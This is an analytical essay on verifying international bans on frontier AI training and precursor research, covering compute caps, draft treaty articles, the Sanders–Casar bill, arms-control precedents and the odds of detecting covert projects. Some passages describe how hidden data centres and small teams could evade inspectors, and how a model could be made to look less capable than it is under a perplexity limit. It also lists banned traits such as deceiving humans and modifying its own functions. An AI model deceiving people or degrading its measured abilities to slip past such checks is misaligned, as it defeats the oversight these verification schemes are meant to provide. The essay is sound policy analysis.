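# Verifying bans on secret AI development and precursor research

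## What would be banned, and what would verifiers have to show?

Developers build modern artificial intelligence (AI) models through training runs. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months adjusting a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters, until the model predicts text, writes code or does other tasks well. The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less hardware. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, a leading model needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run.

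Some researchers think AI development could lead to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, and that humanity might not survive it. They have proposed international agreements to halt development until someone knows how to do it safely. States that distrust one another would probably sign only if they could verify that the others were complying. Verification is hardest against covert projects, meaning AI projects that break the agreement and are hidden from inspectors. Inspectors would also have much more to check if the ban covered research as well as large training runs.

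### Chips, algorithms and data

AI progress depends mainly on compute, algorithms and data (Scher, 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). Compute means chips and the time they run. Algorithms are the methods for laying out a network of parameters and adjusting it. Data is whatever the model learns from, which now includes practice tasks and text that other models wrote. Chips are the obvious input to control because they are physical, expensive and made by a handful of firms, whereas an algorithmic secret may be short enough for one person to memorize. Most proposals therefore begin with a cap on the compute used in any one training run.

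Such a cap limits the number of operations, but developers keep learning to do more with each one. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, explains this through "effective compute." This is the training compute a developer uses multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms and data. If a new method doubles efficiency, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces a model that used to need 2 × 10²⁴, and an inspector counting operations would not notice the change.

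Nobody knows the rate of improvement well. Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold, though Ho acknowledges that the evidence is shoddy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that wants development halted, suggests the fall might be sixtyfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks, for each level of capability, the models that reached it with the least training compute so far, and averages the trends using subjective weights. A fast rate suits MIRI's case for a halt, though sixtyfold is just outside Ho's range.

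Even on the slower estimates, a cap would soon fail to block dangerous models. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and a dangerous model needs 10²⁵. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the model could be trained under the cap in a little over two years. At tenfold a year it would take one year, and at sixtyfold about seven months.

These figures may overstate what would happen under a treaty, because they all come from years when training runs were growing, and some innovations pay off more at larger scale. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI discusses, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If much of the measured progress works like that, a cap that stops runs from growing would also slow the efficiency gains that weaken it. But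 the experiments used tiny models, and applying their results to real ones is a long extrapolation. Ho also suspects that most of the gain came from better data, which would keep improving under a cap unless the agreement dealt with it.

Growth in hardware can also weaken an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival powers while the world's stock of compute keeps growing. As it grows, a secret effort would reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other side less time to respond. In the paper's worked example, cooperation is sustainable through month 18.9, or through month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. The exact figures are specific to that example, but the direction seems right.

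### The fullest proposal

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, is the most complete draft treaty, with fifteen articles and commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states then join. The two countries would be the only initial members of the Executive Council, which would make proactive decisions by consensus, and either could veto the technical body that does the daily work. States outside the coalition would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them.

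The training limits come in bands.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report, no approval |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with code, data and estimated FLOP; written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site; only methods from an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

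The technical body can authorise exceptions, such as for medical systems or self-driving cars. Developers had already trained models above the upper threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that by 2025 about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because they wanted a margin in case algorithms improved.

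People could go on using existing models. The drafters allowed this in 2025 because they thought those models could not do much AI research themselves. In 2026, however, Scher, one of the four drafters, expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research by the time any agreement took effect.

To enforce the training limits, the draft requires states to gather their chips where inspectors can monitor them. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) must be in a declared facility, meaning one its owner has reported. Inspectors then check what the chips are doing, a process called chip-use verification, using cameras, power and network measurements, and reruns of reported work. If they cannot get enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips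 off. Monitors also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site.

The 16-chip threshold follows from the training limits. On the drafters' assumptions, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second, so they would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. An unmonitored cluster of that size could therefore do small jobs freely, but a forbidden training run would be very slow. The drafters admit that finding every cluster above such a low threshold would be challenging.

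That arithmetic also shows why the draft has a separate research pillar. If unrestricted research cut compute needs tenfold a year, a job that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take 10²² after two years, and the same 16 chips would finish it in a week. The technical body could lower the thresholds, but it would then have to find and watch ever smaller clusters, eventually down to consumer machines. Progress also comes in jumps, possibly with little warning. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute needs 7.2-fold, about two years of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI that needed few chips would bypass the thresholds altogether.

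Articles VIII and IX therefore restrict research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification, and sort it into "controlled" work, which may continue under monitoring, and "banned" work. Much of this is precursor research, which prepares a forbidden system but is not the final training run. An agreement that did not restrict it would be a training-only ban. The drafters go further, though they call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". Their reason is that if only one input to AI development is capped, the others can make up the difference. I find this hard to fault, at least for a halt meant to last more than a year or two.

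Even supporters of the design disagree on parts of it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing for a halt, uses the same FLOP thresholds but assigns the work to a new global agency. A majority of the agency's fifteen-member council can approve a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspect site.

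No such agreement is in force, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for one does not exist. MIRI outlines a gradual route that would start with a joint US–Chinese pledge not to use AI for things like cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

### Lawful declarations and missing ones

If governments signed a ban anyway, the verification authority, which collects evidence on compliance, would have to show that declared activity is lawful and that no undeclared activity exists. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate tasks.

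Checking a declaration is laborious, but inspectors know where to start. If a company reports that a data centre spent March running an approved chatbot, inspectors have to establish that the chips did that work, perhaps by rerunning a sample of it and comparing the total work reported with the electricity the site used. They also have to establish that the activity was permitted, since an accurate report can describe a violation. Undeclared activity can take place in a declared data centre, during hours the owner has not accounted for, or in a facility the owner never reported.

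A state that means to cheat will choose the route least likely to expose it, so the whole system is roughly as strong as its weakest check. Suppose inspectors would catch a false declaration 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 25% of the time. The state would build the hidden data centre, and the high detection rate for false declarations would hardly matter. Baker and colleagues add the complication that a state might also spread small violations over several routes.

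Hidden facilities are likely to be that weak point, because verifiers would have to show that none exist. The owner of a declared site must satisfy inspectors or lose the use of its chips, but verifiers looking for an undeclared site have no owner to question and no obvious place to look. A search that finds nothing can't distinguish an honest state from one that hides its facilities well, unless there is good reason to think the search would have found them.

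Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what verifiers could do as a last resort. If verifiers cannot tell what monitored chips are doing, they can cut the power. If they cannot track new chips, they can halt production, because so few factories make them. Neither remedy works on a facility that nobody has found, and as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, that facility can be smaller and look more like an ordinary building. *How to Catch a GPU* covers only technical feasibility, leaving out law and sovereignty, which would mostly make the search even harder.

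Even a state with no secret programme may refuse to let foreigners into its military data centres or classified laboratories, and Barnett points out that its rivals need assurance whether or not there is anything inside. A government that deleted a forbidden model might also have no way of proving that it had kept no copy, because the weights (the numbers that training produces) of even the largest openly released models take up only around one terabyte.

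Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic that states could eventually verify rules on AI, given a lot of engineering work that nobody has done yet. But they consider only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Useful research can be done with far fewer, so applying their optimism to a research ban would need further argument. Little has been written about verifying such a ban. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two include monitoring where AI researchers work, and Scher contributed to both.

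### Who might cheat

How hard all this is depends on who is breaking the rules. Scher has three kinds of violator in mind.

The most dangerous case is a secret state project like the Manhattan Project. It would have very good security and might have its own hidden data centres, and the verification authority might not know it existed. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge, since a project could use them both to test research ideas and to run AI systems that do the research.

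An established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek has the skill to make rapid progress, but its location is known and it generally obeys the law. Governments agree in advance on how to monitor it, and verifiers mostly check declarations.

There are also scattered academics and small groups, perhaps with ideological motives, who have little hardware. Scher expects them to advance slowly if at all, unless one of them finds a new approach to AI. They are hard to list in advance, though some may reveal themselves by publishing their findings.

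It can be hard to tell whether a firm that broke the rules acted alone or on its government's orders. Baker and colleagues suggest judging this partly by who reported the violation. A government should usually notice a large violation in its own territory before other countries do, so its failure to report one would be some evidence that it was involved.

The draft agreement relies on governments to police their own citizens. Article IX requires each party to set up or empower a domestic agency that keeps in touch with researchers and punishes those who do restricted work. Such an agency could be quite effective against a company or a rogue academic, but it would be useless against a project run by its own government. Whistleblowers, international inspectors and other states' intelligence services would have to look for those projects.

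## Where can the line around precursor research be drawn?

An inspector who finds a hidden AI team must still decide whether the team has broken a rule. If the rule is a compute cap, the inspector can decide mostly by calculating how much compute the team used. With a research ban, the decision depends on how the ban defines the forbidden work, and nobody has yet written a definition precise enough for an inspector to use.

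### Article VIII

The most detailed attempt to draw this line is Article VIII of the draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which lists five kinds of restricted research.

| Restricted research | What it could otherwise make possible |
|---|---|
| Better methods for creating frontier models, if they raise capability or make AI cheaper to develop, deploy or use | Dangerous models trained under the compute cap |
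| Training spread over many sites, or suited to consumer hardware | Projects that need no large cluster |
| Approaches to AI other than machine learning (systems that learn from data) | Dangerous systems that need few chips |
| Advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components | More compute from each factory |
| Faster or more efficient AI chip designs | More compute in each hidden cluster |

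A Research Controls division inside the treaty's new agency would decide which work on the restricted list is banned and which is only controlled. Governments would have to open controlled research to the division's review. The article gives no example of either class. The division would also answer researchers' questions about the boundaries and could move those boundaries as conditions change.

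A government therefore couldn't tell before signing which of its laboratories' projects it would have to stop. Scher and colleagues, whose own draft has a parallel article, want the restrictions to be "as narrow as possible" but expect them to be somewhat broad within AI.

There is a decent reason to leave the boundary movable. A note to *Article VIII* points out that AlphaGo, a leading AI system of 2016, doesn't fit neatly into the stages developers now use to describe their work. A precise definition written around AlphaGo would probably have missed much of what came next. But a movable boundary also helps a state that cheats, because if it is caught doing something questionable, it can say that it read the category differently or was about to ask for a ruling.

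No party may fund, host, teach or publish banned research, so the ban reaches well beyond the people doing the experiments. The notes cite American precedents for controlling knowledge in this way. Under the "born secret" doctrine, which goes back to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, certain nuclear information is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. Congress loosened the act in 1954 so that private companies could build a civilian nuclear industry. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the doctrine violates free speech. Officials have also placed hundreds of secrecy orders on patents related to cryptography. These precedents show that a state can restrict technical knowledge for decades, but they all involve a state keeping secrets from others,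 which states are more willing to do than stop their own research.

### Three hard cases

Suppose an engineer at a chatbot company finds a way to run an existing model at half the cost. *Article VIII* is unclear about whether it covers this work, which looks harmless because the treaty lets people keep using existing models. The relevant item begins with methods used to "create" frontier models, and running a finished model doesn't create one. But the same item also mentions the efficiency of AI "deployment, or use", which suggests that the drafters meant to cover such work.

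They would have good reason to. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts practice tasks many times and training strengthens whatever worked. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can take most of the compute. If it takes 80% of a run's compute, halving the compute needed for inference cuts the total by 40%. Scher and colleagues single out innovations that make much better use of inference as a major risk to their agreement. So the engineer's finding should at least be controlled, which would put an ordinary kind of commercial engineering under international review.

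Interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, raises a different difficulty. Advocates of a halt want this research because it might help people make AI safe. Suppose a team studying how models learn arithmetic notices that an internal pattern forms late in training, then finds that reordering the training data makes the pattern form early and saves a fifth of the compute. The project has produced both a safety finding about the pattern and an improvement to training that clearly falls under the first item.

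Nobody could have classified that project when it began, because *Article VIII* depends on what research "would improve", and researchers often learn that only from the result. They could ask the division for a ruling, but every party to the treaty has a representative there, so asking might spread the method. If they kept quiet, an honest laboratory would be holding undeclared restricted knowledge. An inspector who later found the notes would have trouble telling this laboratory from one that had used interpretability as a cover story.

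A new chip design is easier to classify. If the chip runs AI work faster or on less power, the last item in the list covers it, regardless of the designer's intent. Some cases are less clear. A chip for video games may also train models well. Scher and colleagues want the coalition to develop tamper-resistant monitoring mechanisms built into chips, and a team adding those could easily make the chip more efficient too. But a chip matters only once a factory makes it, and few factories can, so verifiers could miss the design and still find the chips. This is seldom true of a training method.

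The list of approved methods that Scher and colleagues propose would partly settle where to draw the line for research on methods. Inspectors would treat an unfamiliar technique in a medium-sized training run as evidence that someone has done restricted research. They can compare code with a list far more reliably than they can predict what a research project will lead to. But they can check only the runs they can see, so they would catch a covert project this way only if it used its discoveries in a declared data centre.

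### Listing dangerous traits

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which describes the forbidden system instead of the forbidden research. The bill is domestic, but it would also require the government to pursue international agreements (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). It is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

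The bill's central definition changed before it was introduced. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released earlier that month, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill as introduced covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Both versions also cover a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would separately pause work on "advanced" AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules. It defines advanced AI as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, which is ten times the limit in the MIRI draft.

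The bill lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which it defines as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. It bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include deceiving humans, hacking into computers, modifying the system's own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

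Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill would already cover existing models. In their own press release, the sponsors claimed that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason is a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, but the evidence supports it on this point. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Lawyers might dispute whether that "greatly" accelerates research, but it plainly automates some of it.

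The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that people conflate giving an AI a task, automating the task completely, automating the whole process around it, and making the field advance faster. In his view, people would still do the parts of research that are hard to write down as tasks, and rules should focus on the closed loop in which AI builds its own successor without human involvement. He considers this a more tractable target than compute thresholds or definitions of superintelligence. Casar has moved in a similar direction, telling an interviewer in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that repeatedly designs better AI) would be an important priority. Reason points out that the existing bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

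A closed loop, with no human involved, would be a clearer standard for a breach than "greatly accelerate". But because it is a way of organising work, a laboratory could get around the rule by having an employee approve each step as a formality. An inspector would then have to judge whether that employee ever changed anything.

Traits have an advantage over research categories because someone who has the system can test for them, but they appear only late in development. An untested idea for a more efficient training method has no traits, and neither does a team's collection of small experiments. A covert project could therefore do years of precursor research before it had anything that clearly failed the test. The bill's ban on funding and developing might cover some of that work, but investigators would then have to prove what the work was going to produce, the same problem *Article VIII*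 has.

### A ceiling on prediction

A ban could set a numerical limit on capability instead of describing research or traits. The limit could, for example, be based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word. If the words that actually come next had probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, the perplexity is

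(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

For three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. The model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. A better predictor has a lower perplexity, so the limit would set a minimum perplexity.

A limit on perplexity would account for gains from more efficient algorithms, which compute caps miss. Verifiers wouldn't need to know which research produced those gains.

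But perplexity leaves out much of what makes models capable. A limit on it would also encourage laboratories to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Dangerous skills might then keep growing with no change in perplexity.

A perplexity limit is also easier to game than an ordinary benchmark. Developers normally have to find a way to score well, but under a limit they would want the model to look worse than it is, and making a good predictor predict badly takes little skill. Inspectors would need to test the model in a form its owner could not degrade. They would also need a model to test. Perplexity could help regulate the pace of development at companies that admit inspectors, but it would not help inspectors recognise forbidden research at a site where they find only notes, code and small experiments.

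### Let the research continue, but in the open

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, avoids much of the difficulty by drawing the line between open and concealed research. In the scenario, the United States and China jointly regulate AI and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Their laboratories work under "total research transparency", which roughly means that anyone can see what an AI researcher can see, including training code and designs, and run the same experiments. The model weights stay locked away, even from the researchers. Governments review the research and agree to ban particular kinds as they come to understand the dangers.

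A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that making research public would make rules easier to check. When METR assessed the risks at several AI companies, it had to justify each question in advance by linking it to a specific danger. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people cannot read, but it could not make open-ended requests, such as asking for a detailed description of the training process. A friend of the author compared this to auditing a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked. If the research were public, outsiders could object to a practice that broke the spirit of a rule, so nobody would have to write down every edge case beforehand. Researchers at rival companies would be especially good at spotting violations and would have a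 strong incentive to report them.

Transparency also makes a hidden project easier to judge once someone finds it. The inspector doesn't have to predict whether a secret experiment would have improved a frontier model, because secret AI research is already an offence. *Article VIII* could gain some of the same benefit if its controlled class were wide and its banned class small. The usual breach would then be failing to report controlled work, and it is much clearer whether work was reported than what it might lead to.

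Under Plan A, companies would lose most of their trade secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The METR author expects governments to settle for a more limited system of outside auditors. Plan A also acknowledges that if someone discovers a fundamentally better way of building AI, the discovery will go straight to any covert projects and no one can take it back. It tries to reduce this danger by steering companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge libraries of practice tasks or methods that work only at large scale. It also expresses the hope that companies will search less eagerly for breakthroughs they cannot keep to themselves.

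Critics in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that this was enough. One wanted nearly the opposite policy: security clearances for researchers, criminal penalties for passing on advanced methods, and Chinese and American officials monitoring each other's laboratories. Another commenter replied that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient method, and either could run it in secret. That seems right. This secrecy would keep a discovery from amateurs and smaller states, but the two governments are the most likely to run a serious covert project. If a discovery is dangerous enough, the only safe outcome is that nobody makes it, which is the best argument for keeping a banned class of research.

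Another commenter suggested heavily restricting the supply of compute without restricting algorithmic progress, which in many cases might gain 15 to 30 years. This approach doesn't require a definition of forbidden research. However, the size at which a hidden cluster becomes dangerous would still shrink, though more slowly than today.

### Precedents in weapons treaties

Arms control has faced the same drafting problem, since weapons start as research. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, but the treaty does not define "manufacture". William Foster, who led the American disarmament agency, told the Senate that year that building a prototype would count, as would making components useful only for a nuclear explosive. Enriching uranium for a peaceful programme would not, provided inspectors had it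 under safeguards. Foster's test depends on finding objects that have only one use, or other facts that reveal a purpose. AI research offers few such objects, since the same improved training method can be used for a medical model and a forbidden one.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 draws the line earlier in the process. It bans countries from "developing" biological weapons but does not mention research. It also covers germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The test depends on purpose because the same culture can be used in a vaccine or a bomb, but purpose is hard to judge, even for a government assessing its own work. In 2001 American journalists revealed that the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs, to study the threat. Officials in Washington had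 disagreed about whether this was legal. The convention has no inspectorate to settle such questions, and the Soviet Union ran a vast biological weapons programme after signing it.

A peaceful-purpose exception would be close to useless in an AI agreement. The people who want a halt fear that a well-meaning company could build a superintelligence it cannot control, and the danger would be the same even if the company's purpose were to cure cancer. *Article VIII* is right to focus on effects instead, even though they are harder to foresee.

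Section T of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is the nearest precedent for a list of forbidden preparatory work. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly follow nuclear material, and a state can do a good deal of bomb design without any. The negotiators therefore named four activities that Iran would not engage in:

- using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices
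- developing systems that set off explosives at many points at once
- developing special cameras and other diagnostics for such explosions
- developing neutron sources driven by explosives

The middle two activities have civilian uses, so Iran could pursue them if the Joint Commission, made up of the deal's parties, approved the work and someone monitored it. This is a tidier version of the controlled and banned classes, except that here the deal's text assigns each activity to its class.

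Section T did not specify who would inspect for compliance. In September 2017 Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, told Reuters that the agency's tools in this area were limited. Iran had promised declarations or access elsewhere in the deal, but Amano could find no such promise in Section T. Russia argued that the section was outside the agency's mandate. Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the United Nations, responded that without inspections the deal was "an empty promise". David Albright and Olli Heinonen, a former chief inspector at the IAEA, had argued a month earlier that checking Section T would require visits to Iranian military sites.

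There was a reasonable case that inspectors could check Section T's ban on weapons design work through another part of the Iran nuclear deal, Section Q. It let the IAEA request access to undeclared places when it had concerns about activities "inconsistent with" the agreement, as forbidden design work surely would be. A dispute over access was meant to end within 24 days. But the agency first had to explain the basis for its concern, so Section Q let inspectors follow up a lead but gave them no routine way to find one. In November 2017 the IAEA listed Section T among the commitments it was monitoring, but that settled little about what it could demand to see, and the United States left the deal the following May.

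The negotiators could have prevented much of that argument by requiring Iran to declare its relevant equipment and giving the IAEA an express right to visit it. That would have worked best for the explosives and the cameras, which are unusual physical objects. Computer modelling, which Section T banned without exceptions, is the item most like precursor research. It needs only ordinary computers and a few skilled people, so even with a clear right of access, inspectors would not have known which computers to examine.

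## How does a research ban change the cost of secrecy?

A ban on precursor research might be worth having even if inspectors could rarely check compliance directly, because it changes what a cheating government has to hide and for how long.

Under a training-only ban, most of the preparation for a forbidden training run is legal. A government's laboratories can hire researchers, publish papers and run thousands of experiments below the cap, and a foreign spy who reads their email will find no violation. The government has to hide only the last step, the training run itself, which it does on chips that verifiers don't know about. This quick move from a position prepared in advance is called a breakout, and it might take a few months.

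A research ban outlaws the preparation for a large training run as well as the run itself. A secret project then has to start hiding at its first forbidden experiment, perhaps years before the run, and a job offer or laboratory notebook could expose it during that time. Under a ban on training alone, the same notebook would not be evidence of a violation. How much this helps depends on how clearly the agreement separates banned work from controlled work, since a project that can pass its work off as interpretability research still has some cover.

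A covert project would also need more people of its own under a research ban, because it would lose outside help. While research is legal, the project can copy methods published by thousands of people elsewhere, hire consultants and work with foreign universities. Gan's model suggests that this help could matter a lot. In the model, a follower six months behind the leader gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion, meaning methods that spread from the leader. That figure is derived from Gan's assumptions about the size of the lead and the time needed to close it, not measured. Diffusion also fades as the follower catches up, so under a research ban, a covert project that reached the frozen frontier would have nobody left to copy.

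A ban can't remove what people already know, though. The hidden phase starts from the state of the art on the day governments sign, and it could be brief if only one good idea is missing for a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in letting existing chips survive. A state that decided to ignore the agreement might move quickly if it still had chips, but it might need a decade or more if it had neither chips nor the factories that make them. Restricting research can lengthen the delay while leaving the hardware in place.

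### A made-up example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and none of them is an estimate. Suppose verifiers have the same chance p of discovering a covert project in each month that it runs. The chance that they discover it at some point in n months is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table compares three projects. Its last column supposes that other governments need six months to do anything about a discovery.

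| Project | Monthly chance of discovery | Hidden months | Chance of discovery | Chance of discovery with six months to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout under a training-only ban | 2% | 6 | 11% | 0% |
| Full project under a research ban | 2% | 48 | 62% | 57% |
| Tiny team under a research ban | 0.2% | 48 | 9% | 8% |

Lengthening a secret project from 6 months to 48 raises the chance of discovery from 11% to 62%, even though verifiers are no better at detecting it. The gain is larger when a response takes time. If it takes six months, a six-month project will finish before anyone can stop it, while a four-year project can be stopped if it is discovered in its first three and a half years.

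A longer hidden phase also lowers the monthly chance of discovery that verifiers need. To have an even chance of catching a six-month project, they need an 11% chance of discovering it each month, while 1.4% is enough for a 48-month project. The relationship is much the same in Gan's model, where deterring a follower that can catch up in 4.4 months takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring one that needs 12 months.

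The tiny team is a problem for this argument, because it hides for four years and is still slightly less likely to be exposed than the six-month breakout. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on whether AI companies could automate their research in secret, notes that the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know. Suppose each person has a 0.02% chance per month of exposing the project. A hundred people then produce the 2% monthly risk in the table, and ten people produce the 0.2%. The overall risk depends roughly on people multiplied by months, which is 600 for the breakout and 480 for the tiny team. Extra years of hiding therefore help verifiers only if the work also needs a fair number of people, or equipment that someone might notice.

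Using more sites also makes a secret training run more likely to be discovered. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers a run spread over S hidden sites. Inspectors visit k of the N places that could conceal one, and recognise a hidden site with probability d when they visit it. The probability that all the sites escape detection is about (1 − d × k/N)^S. If inspectors visit 30% of the candidate places and recognise half of the hidden sites they visit, a single site escapes detection 85% of the time, while five sites all escape 44% of the time.

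The 62% is probably too high even if the average monthly chance of discovery is 2%, because some projects would hide better than others. Suppose half of covert projects are careless, with a 3.8% monthly chance of discovery, and half are careful, with a 0.2% chance. The average is still 2%, but verifiers would find only 47% of the projects over 48 months. They would catch most of the careless ones and miss most of the careful ones. A government that risks sanctions or an attack on its data centres would presumably try hard to be careful.

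### How much hardware does research need?

If a few people with a few chips could do all the precursor research, every serious covert project would look like a tiny team. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the best evidence on how much hardware this research takes. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in pretraining two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations in all the original paper's experiments and noted how much hardware the researchers had, wherever the paper gave enough detail.

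The innovations often took little compute to develop. A cap on total operations at the level used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of them. So would a hardware cap of 8 H100s, half the size of the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. The transformer is an extreme case. All the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced it took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with less than a tenth of the power of a single H100. Under the MIRI draft, anyone could do a training run 250 times as large without reporting it.

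Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations. They were mostly faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so testing them did not require training a whole model. Some still needed many chips for a short time. The experiments in the paper on ZeRO, which splits the memory needed for training across many chips, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

The result that makes a research ban look necessary also makes it hard to enforce. If half the innovations fit under a strict compute cap, the cap won't stop research, and Barnett, who works at MIRI, concludes that caps would need legal rules alongside them. But those innovations could be developed in a room that nobody would think to inspect.

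The study probably understates how much compute research takes in practice. Papers describe the experiments that worked and usually leave out earlier failures. Other teams then often use much more compute to confirm that an idea still works in large models. Barnett also had no access to the methods of closed companies and left out everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. But researchers with little compute would waste less of it, so they could need less than the published totals.

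Among innovations that used more than negligible FLOP, the operations used per innovation also grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware about twofold. If that continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would involve around 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone running a covert laboratory would have much more hardware to hide. I wouldn't rely on this trend, because it comes from years in which leading laboratories had more compute every year and used it. Barnett expects that scarcity would push researchers towards smaller experiments and methods that suit small systems.

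### Discoveries that pay off only at scale

Barnett counts every innovation equally, whether minor or a breakthrough. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much the innovations improved training efficiency. They began with an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Then they trained small models, removed modern components one at a time, and measured how much more compute the models needed to perform equally well. Most components gave less than a twofold gain in efficiency, and all of them together gave less than a tenfold gain.

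Most of the missing progress seems to come from two changes that help more as training runs get larger. The larger was the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer. If the transformer's advantage kept growing as it did in the small experiments, it reached 352-fold in the training runs of 2023. The second change was a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, which added a further 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

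A small hidden team would benefit much less from discoveries like these. For training runs of around 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold, which is less than hardware improved over a similar period. The team might also fail to recognise a good discovery. Even OpenAI researchers got the older rule for dividing compute wrong in 2020, partly because their experiments were small. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods might make small models worse and large ones better, and a team with few chips would discard such methods.

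These results should also be treated with caution. The 352-fold figure is extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters, and the reconstruction is a factor of 6.5 below the original estimate. It stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, and the experiments did not test improvements in data.

The transformer is a further complication because it was the most scale-dependent of the innovations but also one of those that took the fewest resources to discover. It already beat the LSTM in small experiments, so a tiny team could have found it. But that team could not have known that it would keep improving through another six years of growth in compute. Scher cites experienced developers who report that many ideas look good in small experiments and then disappoint in large ones.

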